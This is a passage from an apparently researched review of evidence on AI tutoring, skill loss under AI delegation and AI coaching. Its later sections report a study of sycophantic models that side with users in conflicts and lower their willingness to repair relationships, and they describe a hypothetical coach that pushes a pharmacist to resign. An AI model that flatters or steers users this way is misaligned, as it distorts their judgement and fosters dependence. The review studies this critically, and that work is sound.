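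The trial provides even less evidence about tutoring. The assistant answered questions directly unless an instructor switched it to a mode that guided students towards the answer, and only two instructors ended the term with that mode on. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The trial is much better evidence that students may ignore a tutor placed on a course page than that AI tutors lower grades. Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, who co-wrote the paper, told Palmer that the study had no clear findings. Her caution seems right, since the evidence on grades is weak.

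Two other projects got more students to engage. *Let's Chat* (2026) reports an experiment in which an older kind of chatbot, one that doesn't generate text, messaged students first. The chatbot raised their final grades and their use of existing help such as tutoring. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another of Jing Liu's studies, in which teachers in Arizona could assign problems on Goblins, a maths site with an AI tutor. About half of 6,000 middle-school pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. The study didn't assign pupils to Goblins at random, so the keener ones may have done more problems.

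### Compared with what?

The measured effect of an AI tutor depends on what the comparison students were doing. Most of the trials that found gains compared AI with a textbook or a search engine. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding comparison, an active-learning physics class at Harvard, where students work on problems during the lesson instead of mainly listening.

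According to KQED, half the students in the trial learned one topic in class while the others learned it from an AI tutor in their rooms, and the next week they swapped. Students took short tests before and after each lesson, and they learned more from the tutor on both topics, surface tension and fluid flow. Hendrick (2025), in *The emerging evidence on AI tutoring*, reports a sample of 194 and a median gain with the tutor more than double the gain in class. Because every student tried both methods, a difference in ability between the two groups can't easily explain the result.

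However, the conditions were unusually favourable. The tutoring sessions were scheduled and supervised over Zoom, as KQED points out, so they don't show how many students would have used the tutor on their own. The tests came straight after each lesson, so they don't measure what students remembered at the end of term. According to EdSurge's *AI Won't Replace Educators but It Is Changing How Students Learn*, the researchers cautioned that structured AI tutoring may not suit work that combines many concepts.

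*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) compared AI with human tutors for 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, who got help by text chat on a maths platform. Pupils helped by the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had human tutors alone. But a human tutor reviewed the AI's replies (Stanford SCALE, *Research Notes*), so the result is for the AI and a tutor working together.

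A later LearnLM trial, which Contractor and Reyes summarise, compared AI tutoring with ordinary lessons in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, some classrooms used Google's Gemini, in a mode designed for guided learning, in half of their weekly lessons, while the others continued as usual. Pupils in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 SD higher on an unassisted test. This is some of the best evidence for AI tutoring because whole classes used it for two months, although Google ran the trial of its own tool.

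AI help can also take time away from practice. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared practice software with and without AI support among more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly. A pupil who keeps making the same mistake probably needs the AI's explanations, while one who already understands the method may need the extra questions.

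### Homework since ChatGPT

Trials last minutes or weeks, but records of ordinary study cover years. Rismanchian and colleagues used ten years of data from ALEKS, a maths platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. McGraw Hill employs all but one of the researchers. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students must solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. A general decline in effort should affect both kinds of problem.

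After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time students spent on word problems fell steadily relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, it fell 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. On a separate placement test, college students also sped up on word problems, but only when they took it unsupervised.

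The researchers then examined supervised questions that tested whether students had retained the material. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A drop of that size would lower a student's odds from 1.5 to 1.125, or from 60% right to about 53%.

That estimate is much less secure than the one for study time. It rests on 6,698 answers rather than the 3.2 million records of learning, and the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 2% to 44%. The answers also come from the placement test, so the study doesn't show that the students who rushed their homework were the ones who forgot the material. The records don't show who used AI either, so the researchers had to infer it from patterns in the data. Their inference about study time is persuasive, because it is hard to think of another reason students would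 hurry only through problems they can paste into an AI tool, and only when nobody is watching.

Strömberg and colleagues (2026) looked for a more direct link between rushing and forgetting among Chinese secondary students. According to Contractor and Reyes, AI use was associated with lower exam scores mainly among students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored the same. Because the students set their own pace, the comparison can't show whether slower AI users did better because they spent more time thinking or because careful students both take longer and learn more.

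### Why the trials disagree

| Study | Model | Study time | Comparison | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bastani and colleagues** | GPT-4 | Set sessions | Textbook practice | Unaided exam | 17% lower; no clear change with hints |
| **Grace Liu and colleagues**, second experiment | GPT-5 | Set number of problems | Same problems, no AI | Unaided, at once | 71% solved against 77% |
| **Contractor and Reyes** | GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | Same task, no AI | Unaided, at once and after a week | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |
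| **Fischer and colleagues** | Based on GPT-4 | 25 minutes | Textbook only | Unaided, at once | +0.34 SD; +0.13 SD after a wait |
| **Kestin and colleagues** | Based on ChatGPT | Scheduled lesson | Active-learning class | At once | Median gain more than doubled |
| **Jing Liu and colleagues** | GPT-4o | Up to the student | Same course, no assistant | Final grades | −0.37 SD |

Model quality explains little of this variation. The table shows both a gain and a loss with GPT-4o, and people did worse after using GPT-5, the most capable model listed.

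How study time was set explains more of the difference in results. Grace Liu's participants had a set number of problems, so the AI let them finish with less work. The Middlebury students had a set number of minutes, and they used some of the time they saved on writing to read. Homework is usually like the first case, because students stop when it is done. A teacher could assign half an hour of study instead of ten problems, though she couldn't easily check that students did it at home. Set sessions are not enough by themselves, since the Turkish pupils had them and still did worse.

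The kind of learning may explain some of the rest. Solving equations and adding fractions are procedures, which people learn largely by doing them, so students who get the answer from an AI miss the practice. The tests in Middlebury and Berlin mostly covered facts and concepts, which students can learn from a clear explanation. The Berlin students also had nothing to hand in, so there was no work for the AI to do for them. None of these trials varied only the kind of task, so this remains a conjecture. The Middlebury students' better unaided essays are slight evidence against it, since writing an analysis is also a skill.

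Delaying the test could make the measured benefit of AI smaller or larger. In Middlebury the estimated lead went from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9 within a week, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the lead really shrank. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 and gave some of them an AI that wrote code. Contractor and Reyes report that those with AI did far better during the lessons but no better on a test straight afterwards. A week later they had a modest lead in modifying code, which could easily be due to chance.

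### What students think they learned

Students' own impressions of how much AI helps them learn are a poor substitute for an unassisted test. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had worked without AI how much it would have raised their scores on the second test. Their average guess was 25.5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.0. Using it and then taking a test without it may have corrected their expectations.

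Teachers could give a short unaided quiz after a chatbot session so that students see what they retained. Without one, students' confidence can rise while their scores stay flat. UMass Amherst describes a comparison of two sections of an economics course, one with 29 students who were guided in using AI and one with 28 who could not use it. The students with AI were more engaged and more confident, but their exam scores were no higher. With classes that small, the comparison could have detected only a large difference in scores.

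## Loss of skill under repeated AI help

Students eventually sit an exam without AI, but most working adults never do, so a programmer or doctor can use an assistant for years before anyone finds out what she could do without it.

### Lost, never learned, or given up

Suppose an accountant whose software does the tax calculations can't do them by hand. She may have been good at them once and become rusty, or she may have started work after the software arrived and never learned. Or she may have chosen to let the skill go so she could spend her time advising clients.

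Many writers call both of the first two cases *deskilling*. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on generative AI and human skills, describes a proposal to use that word only for the loss of skills people once had, and to call the failure to acquire a skill *never-skilling*. An accountant who chose to give up the skill can't do the calculations either, but she approves of the trade.

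Each case needs different evidence. To show that a skill has decayed, researchers have to test the same people before and after a period of AI use. To show that people failed to acquire a skill, they need a comparison group that practised it. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) points out that scoring below such a group doesn't mean getting worse, since both groups may have improved. To find out whether people gave up a skill on purpose, researchers have to ask them, preferably before they come to rely on the tool.

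Some evidence of skill loss is older than generative AI. Trattner cites a 2014 aviation study by Casner and colleagues, which found that rarely practised flying skills decline in automated cockpits. Mental skills, such as navigating and remembering procedures, declined most.

### A model of skill and delegation

Someone who hands more work to an AI practises less. As her own work gets worse, the AI looks better by comparison, so she hands over even more. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop mathematically.

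In the model, a person faces many similar tasks. Her skill is θ, a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect performance. She delegates a share p of the tasks to an AI with skill θₐ. The loss on a task is the squared distance from perfection, so it is (1 − θ)² when she does the work and (1 − θₐ)² when the AI does it. Her skill and her delegation then change over time:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

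dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is what she learns from the tasks she does herself. She learns more when she still has many errors to correct. Δpθ is the skill she loses through the tasks she delegates, and Δ sets the strength of that decay. The second equation compares her loss with the AI's. She delegates more when the AI does better and less when she does, and the constant κ sets how fast she adjusts. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

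Suppose first that her employer fixes the share she delegates. Her skill then settles where learning balances decay:

θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With a decay strength of 2 and 30 per cent delegation, this gives 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 0.54. She ends up there whether she starts as a near-beginner or a near-expert. With no delegation, she would approach 1.

If she can adjust her delegation, there are two possible long-run outcomes. Either she approaches full skill and stops delegating, or she delegates everything and her skill disappears. The tipping point between them lies where her skill equals the AI's, so that she has no reason to change how much she delegates, and where learning also balances decay:

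p = (1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

With Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the tipping point is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. With an AI skill of 0.8, it is 0.2 / 1.8, or one ninth.

A small difference in how much people delegate at first can lead to opposite outcomes. Two people with a skill of 0.5 might each work with an AI that is exactly as good, one delegating 30 per cent of her tasks and the other 40 per cent. For the first, the bracket in the skill equation is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05, so she improves, overtakes the AI and begins to delegate less. For the second, it is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, so she gets worse, falls behind the AI and begins to delegate more.

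A better AI makes losing the skill more likely. The threshold of one ninth is for someone whose own skill is 0.8, and Huang and Vishnoi prove that it is no higher for people with less skill. The woman who could safely delegate 30 per cent to the weaker AI would therefore lose her skill if she delegated that much to the stronger one.

Someone who delegates tasks to an AI might not notice the effect on her skill for some time, because her results improve at first. If she has a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30 per cent of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5, her average loss across all her tasks initially falls from 0.36 to about 0.33. But Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually does worse than if she had never used it. Even if she eventually approaches full skill, she takes longer than she would have through practice alone.

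That proof assumes that with enough unaided practice, a person can get arbitrarily close to perfect and therefore surpass any imperfect AI. This is often false. If the AI is better than she could ever become, she can still lose her skill, but her results need not get worse as long as the AI is available.

In the model, delegated tasks also teach her nothing, an unused skill decays to zero, and she judges the AI's performance accurately. Huang and Vishnoi relaxed several of these assumptions. If she learns from the AI's work half as strongly as her skill decays, and the AI's skill is 0.8, the worse outcome is a skill of about 0.27 instead of zero. She is more likely to reach the worse outcome if she overestimates the AI. Both outcomes persisted across the variants, although the evidence comes largely from simulations and partial analysis.

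Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show the general pattern of change and have not calibrated it to real people, so the one-third figure does not establish a safe level of delegation. The model predicts that people who start on opposite sides of the boundary will drift apart in skill. Testing this would mean following workers for months and occasionally giving them a task without AI.

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, give a similar warning using a different model. In it, workers choose how much effort to make by weighing the burden of that effort against the output it adds. Better AI lets them get by with less effort, but they also need effort to build skill. Suppose skilled workers produce 10 units without AI and 12 with it, while unskilled workers produce 6 and 8. AI raises output at both skill levels, but if it also reduces the skilled share of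 the workforce from 80 per cent to 20 per cent, average output falls from 9.2 to 8.8.

In this model, unreliable AI can lower output even if nobody's skill changes, because people put in less effort expecting the AI to work, and on some tasks it doesn't. Aouad and colleagues also find that a workforce can split into high-skill and low-skill groups when people differ in how well they handle the AI's mistakes. Like Huang and Vishnoi's results, these findings show what could happen under certain conditions but don't measure how often it does.

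### Programmers learning a new library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who used the programming language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

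The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. Finding errors may be the most important skill on the quiz for someone who will later have to check code written by an AI.

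Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had it write all the code** | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| **Asked questions at first, then had it write the code** | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| **Had it find or check for errors, again and again** | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| **Asked only about concepts** | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
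| **Asked for code together with explanations** | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| **Had it write code, then asked questions about the code** | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who had the AI write everything, and they scored about as well as the group without AI. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working. The best score came from two people, who may have been more curious than the rest.

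The programmers failed to learn something new, which is different from losing a skill they had. The study lasted about an hour, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught up after a week of using Trio at work. The study's AI assistant answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin suspect that programmers would learn even less with tools that write code without being asked, since composing a question takes some thought.

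Other experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants worked out the root cause of a problem, some with AI, then answered questions about it without AI. AI users did no worse on these questions than the other participants, and among the less educated they did slightly better. But the questions were about the case they had just worked on, so good answers may reflect memory of the case more than better problem-solving. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues, who gave AI to consultants without technical training and compared it to an exoskeleton. The consultants lost no skill, but they didn't gain any either, since they could do data-science tasks with AI but not after losing access to it.

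### Doctors looking for polyps

The most widely discussed evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some hospitals use software that marks possible growths on the live video. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

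A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The uncertainty range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

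If the software caused the drop, a few months of using it lowered experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth. The study can't establish that the software was the cause, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never got it. The second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or detection may have been falling at these centres anyway. The analysis adjusted for other recorded factors, but that can't rule out unrecorded differences.

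*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. In the trial, 13 doctors did 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

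| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less experienced doctors (7)** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors (6)** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some examinations when they did their unaided ones, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, doctors who alternate between examinations with and without it would be at the greatest risk.

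The Norwegian trial is also weaker evidence of safety than its size suggests. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the software, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign doctors to get the software now or a year later, and have both groups do some examinations without it throughout.

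### Puzzles with an assistant that is always right

When an AI makes mistakes, it is hard to tell whether people learned less because they relied on it or because it misled them. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) ruled out the second explanation by simulating an assistant that was always correct. Their 124 participants, all American adults with degrees, put six objects in order using five logical clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the position of one object and used up a small part of the points that earned them a bonus.

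People tended to get faster with practice. From the first part to the last, those without AI gained 1.95 correct objects a minute, those with expensive help 1.66, and those with cheap help 1.32. The order fits the idea that easy help slows learning, but chance could explain the differences. In the last part, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, though the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. The results may be weak partly because about 40% of the people who could ask for help never did.

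People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. An extra minute of working alone, out of the 20 minutes, was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. Wu and colleagues caution that this is only an association, because people chose when to ask. Someone who enjoys puzzles might both wait longer before asking and improve more.

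### Gains that lasted

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant in stages. The agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average with the assistant, and the least skilled and experienced agents resolved 30% more. According to Riva and colleagues, the agents kept part of their gains when outages forced them to work without it.

The developers had trained the assistant on the conversations of the company's best agents, so a newcomer saw many times a day how an expert would answer. She could see at once how the customer reacted, and could reuse the reply later without the assistant. But outages are short, so they don't show how much she would remember after several months without it.

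Among patent lawyers, by contrast, Riva and colleagues report that AI improved juniors' drafts more than seniors' while they had it. But on a later task without AI, most of the lasting advantage was among the senior lawyers, and the juniors had gained nothing on average. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes both groups drafting sections of patents and criticising existing drafts, with and without AI, and repeating the tasks three months later. Raters judged the work without knowing who had used AI.

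A senior lawyer already knows what a good patent claim looks like, so she may notice when the AI words one better than she would have and adopt the technique. A junior lawyer who sees the same claim may not understand why it is good. If this explanation is right, the people whose work improves most with AI can be the ones who learn least from it. But it fits the support agents less well, since the assistant appears to have helped newcomers among them learn faster. Patent drafting may be harder to learn from examples, and lawyers get much slower feedback than someone talking to a customer.

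### The calculator argument

Few people regret that they can no longer do long division quickly, because the skill was useful mainly for its answers, and a calculator gives those faster and more accurately and is nearly always at hand. If AI is like a calculator in these ways, people who rely on it for routine work are making a sensible trade. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which freed professionals from raw calculation so they could look for better bookkeeping and tax strategies.

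The *extended-mind view* goes further. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who carries a notebook everywhere and writes down everything he needs to know. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. On this view, testing a programmer without her AI reveals as little about her real abilities as testing Otto without his notebook reveals about his.

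The view is a useful reminder that nobody thinks without tools, and that an unassisted test measures only one kind of capacity. But it supports dependence only on tools that resemble Otto's notebook. Otto wrote the entries himself, can read all of them, and knows they will be the same tomorrow. A company can change or withdraw an AI model overnight, and users can't inspect how it reaches its answers. Riva and colleagues similarly say that, for an organisation, whether knowledge is in people or in tools matters less than whether the organisation can access, control, verify and transfer it.

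### Judgement and supervision

The main reply to the calculator argument is that people need judgement, unlike arithmetic, to supervise the tool. An accountant can forget long division and still notice that a total is ten times too large. But if she lets an AI decide which tax rules apply to a client, she will notice a wrong choice only if she understands the rules well enough to choose them herself. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and employs Tamkin, gives this reason in its summary of the programmer study, saying that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high.

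The reply is strong for work that only an expert can check, but many people successfully supervise work they can't do. A shop owner who hires a programmer can see whether customers are able to place orders, and she can pay someone else to look for security holes. She would need to know how to program only to catch faults that she and anyone she could ask for help would otherwise miss.

Human supervision can also make results worse. Riva and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help on tasks where people outperformed the AI. If an AI diagnoses a disease better than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it may do more harm than good. Keeping a skill in order to supervise AI is therefore most valuable for tasks where people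 still notice things the AI misses, and AI progress can reduce the number of such tasks.

Relying on AI can be reasonable for one person but harmful if everyone does it. A senior engineer may lose little by letting AI write her code, since she learned to read code long ago. But the juniors her firm will need in her role in fifteen years may never learn to check the work if they delegate as much as she does. Riva and colleagues describe a theoretical model in which accurate AI advice makes people study less, until the general knowledge they all draw on begins to decline. No one has observed this in a real organisation, but it would be hard to detect from individual choices, since each could be sensible.

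### Reliance a person would endorse

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under this document, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude should just provide the code. The situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

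The document discusses reliance on a source for information separately. People rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without being able to check what they learn, and Askell and colleagues consider this healthy if the source is reliable and people would adjust their trust if that changed. They also want Claude to help people be "smarter and saner" by their own lights. The document describes Anthropic's intentions and acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended.

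This standard depends on whether a person endorses her dependence, so the accountant who gave up calculation on purpose meets it. But a person who never learned to program may approve of her dependence only because she can't tell what she is missing. Her approval would count for more if she had tried to learn first.

People can also approve of each request without approving of the result. A programmer might reasonably have Claude fix one error on a busy afternoon, and make the same decision every afternoon for two years. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the outcome depends on the share of work she delegates, so she can't see the problem in any single request. She would have to consider the whole pattern, which she could do only if she knew how her unaided work had changed.

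The condition about trust also requires that someone can detect errors. Most readers of an encyclopedia can't, but they can rely on experts who complain when an article is wrong. People can therefore safely give up many skills as long as enough others keep those skills and have a way to report errors.

The standard requires different answers for different people. A baker who wants a script to sort her orders probably has no reason to learn programming, while a trainee engineer who asks for the same script may need the practice. Their requests could be identical, so an assistant that doesn't know which of them it is helping has to ask or guess.

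## AI coaches and advisers

When a baker and a trainee engineer ask for the same script, an assistant has to guess which of them wants to learn. A coaching system can find out more easily, because most of its job is asking questions. But coaches often help with choices that have no known right answer, such as whether to leave a job, so nobody can test the user's judgement by marking her decision.

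### What happens in a session

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested an AI career coach called Leon, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. A session took about 22 minutes and 49 messages. Leon asked about the user's background, then the activities that gave her energy, then her priorities, and finally helped her write goals. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) describes a coach for university students that kept a record of earlier sessions so it could follow up on old goals and worries. The coach asked whether part of a goal felt unrealistic and praised small steps, such as just opening a presentation on a hard day.

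Any of these steps can strengthen a person's judgement or take its place.

| Step | Strengthens her judgement | Replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| **Eliciting a goal** | She says what she wants, and the coach presses her to make it precise. | The coach proposes a goal and she agrees. |
| **Asking** | The questions bring out facts and worries she had left out. | The questions lead to an answer the coach already favours. |
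| **Suggesting** | She gets several options and works out what each would cost her. | She gets one plan and comes back for the next instruction. |
| **Reminding** | She chooses the moment and ties it to something in her day. | The reminder becomes her only reason to act. |
| **Praising** | The coach names what she did well, so she can do it again. | The coach approves of whatever she decides. |

### Whether to leave a job

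Suppose a pharmacist tells an AI coach late one evening that she has been passed over for promotion and is thinking of resigning. The coach replies that her manager sounds toxic, that someone with her experience will easily find a better-paid job, and that she should resign by the end of the month. She asks what to write, and it drafts a letter, which she sends unchanged.

Anthropic uses a similar decision to illustrate three ways a conversation can disempower someone. She may come away with false beliefs about her prospects, give pay or a job title more weight than the work she cares about, or send a letter that doesn't express her own motives. All three could have happened to the pharmacist in ten minutes, since the coach had no information about local vacancies and only her side of the story.

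In another version of the evening, the coach asks whether she wanted to leave before she lost the promotion. She realises she liked the job until her night shifts began in the spring. The coach asks what she would need to know before deciding, and she lists how long her savings would last, whether her manager would change the shifts, and what pharmacists at a nearby clinic think of working there. It suggests she find these things out before she writes anything. Two weeks later it asks what she has learned, and she makes up her mind.

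She might resign in both versions. The difference would show later, if the clinic disappointed her too and she had to work out why.

The second version isn't always better. If she has been thinking about this for a year and only wants help with the wording, questions about her priorities waste her time and treat her as confused about a decision she has already made. Questions can also steer what she thinks about, even when the coach recommends nothing, for example if it asks four questions about pay and one about her colleagues.

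### Coaching trials

The trial of Leon compared the coach with a written exercise and with no help. Schimpf and colleagues randomly assigned 517 employed adults, mostly in Britain and the United States, to three groups and asked everyone to set three career goals for the coming month. One group just typed them in. Another first spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions on much the same topics as Leon covered. The third talked to Leon. Two weeks later, 323 people who had passed the attention checks rated their progress on a seven-point scale.

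Progress averaged 3.02 with no help, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.45 with Leon. Leon's users were 0.33 SD ahead of people with no help, but only 0.08 SD ahead of those with the questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the benefit may come from thinking about one's goals, which doesn't require AI. However, the questionnaire's lead over no help was too uncertain to confirm this.

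Leon's clearest advantage over the questionnaire was that people felt 0.43 SD more accountable for their progress, and those who felt more accountable tended to progress further. *Self-concordance*, the degree to which people pursue a goal for their own reasons and not under pressure, was about the same in all three groups. The conversation seems to have helped more by making people feel accountable than by teaching them to plan. Someone who works towards a goal because she will have to report on it may stop when nobody asks. The trial ended when the researchers asked people about their progress, so it can't show whether they kept going afterwards.

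Leon's users also wrote more specific goals, which scored 2.04 out of 4 compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire group. This could be a lasting skill, but the users did not set new goals without Leon during the trial.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) provides better evidence that gains can last. In this trial, people recovering from a breakup had one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about the relationship. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points among those who responded, compared with 7.26 points in the control group, a difference of 0.26 SD. The difference had been larger after a week. Most of the recovery would evidently have happened anyway, but the single session still had a detectable effect after a month. It is unknown whether it would help anyone through their next breakup.

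*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared two versions of a chatbot that coached people to be more active. The empathetic version tended to do better on step counts and on people's intention to follow its advice, and people trusted it more, though the plainer version remained competitive in average ratings. Higher step counts during coaching don't show that people have learned to stay active on their own.

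The findings on general wellbeing are less encouraging. According to *Who's in Charge?*, two randomised trials of sustained AI use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing or psychosocial health. Yet according to the title of Luettgau's paper, people readily follow personal advice from AI. A coaching company that measured only whether users took its advice would have counted that trial as a success.

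### Two weeks without AI

A useful adviser may also take the place of other people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half, chosen at random, had to stop using AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, while a browser extension blocked more than 30 services.

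Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. This group also met more people in person and felt better supported, and their working time did not change significantly. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. General wellbeing and mood did not change significantly, as in earlier trials of similar length.

Few participants used ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations participants shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked family for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues, but only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. The pharmacist may be missing a conversation with a friend who has heard her complain about three previous managers.

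The trial probably provides little evidence about people who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and the most dependent users would likely refuse. The one-day group, which had much less money at stake, also had more dropouts. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts and got similar results, but the effects are small enough to leave some doubt.

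At the later follow-up, the two-week group also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 SD each. Neither difference had been significant when the two weeks ended. People may have rediscovered what they could do alone, or they may have been proud of finishing a hard task. An unassisted test would help tell these explanations apart.

### Flattering advice

Advisers can also do harm by agreeing too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time.

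The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across model generations. People's responses to flattery are less likely to have changed. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or an unflattering model. After eight turns, those with the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict.

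Neither a warm, humanlike style nor telling people that the advice came from an AI made a significant difference to these judgements. Whether they saw the adviser as objective mattered more, and flattery influenced them more when they did. A coach that sounds dispassionate could therefore still flatter its user.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with less agreeable advice, but did not include a group that received no advice. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from unflattering models persuading people that they were at fault. That would still be a reason to prefer those models when the person was in fact at fault. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

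People rated the flattering replies as better, trusted those models more and were more inclined to use them again. The paper's title uses the word "dependence" for this, though it isn't dependence in the sense of needing the system. These reactions give companies a reason to make their models flatter people, much as some of Carroll and colleagues' objectives reward changing what a person wants. If the pharmacist's coach convinces her that her manager is entirely to blame, she is less likely to have the conversation that might fix her shifts and more likely to come back to the coach.

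### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

One response to these problems is to instruct an AI adviser not to give advice. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave models this instruction in *Deflecting the Value Compass* and measured the effect on people's values.

The 200 American participants each considered three real dilemmas posted by people seeking advice. One person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where his partner was happy. Another had a sports scholarship, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third planned to move away from a family that relied on his rent and his care for a younger sibling. For each dilemma, participants wrote the advice they would give and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

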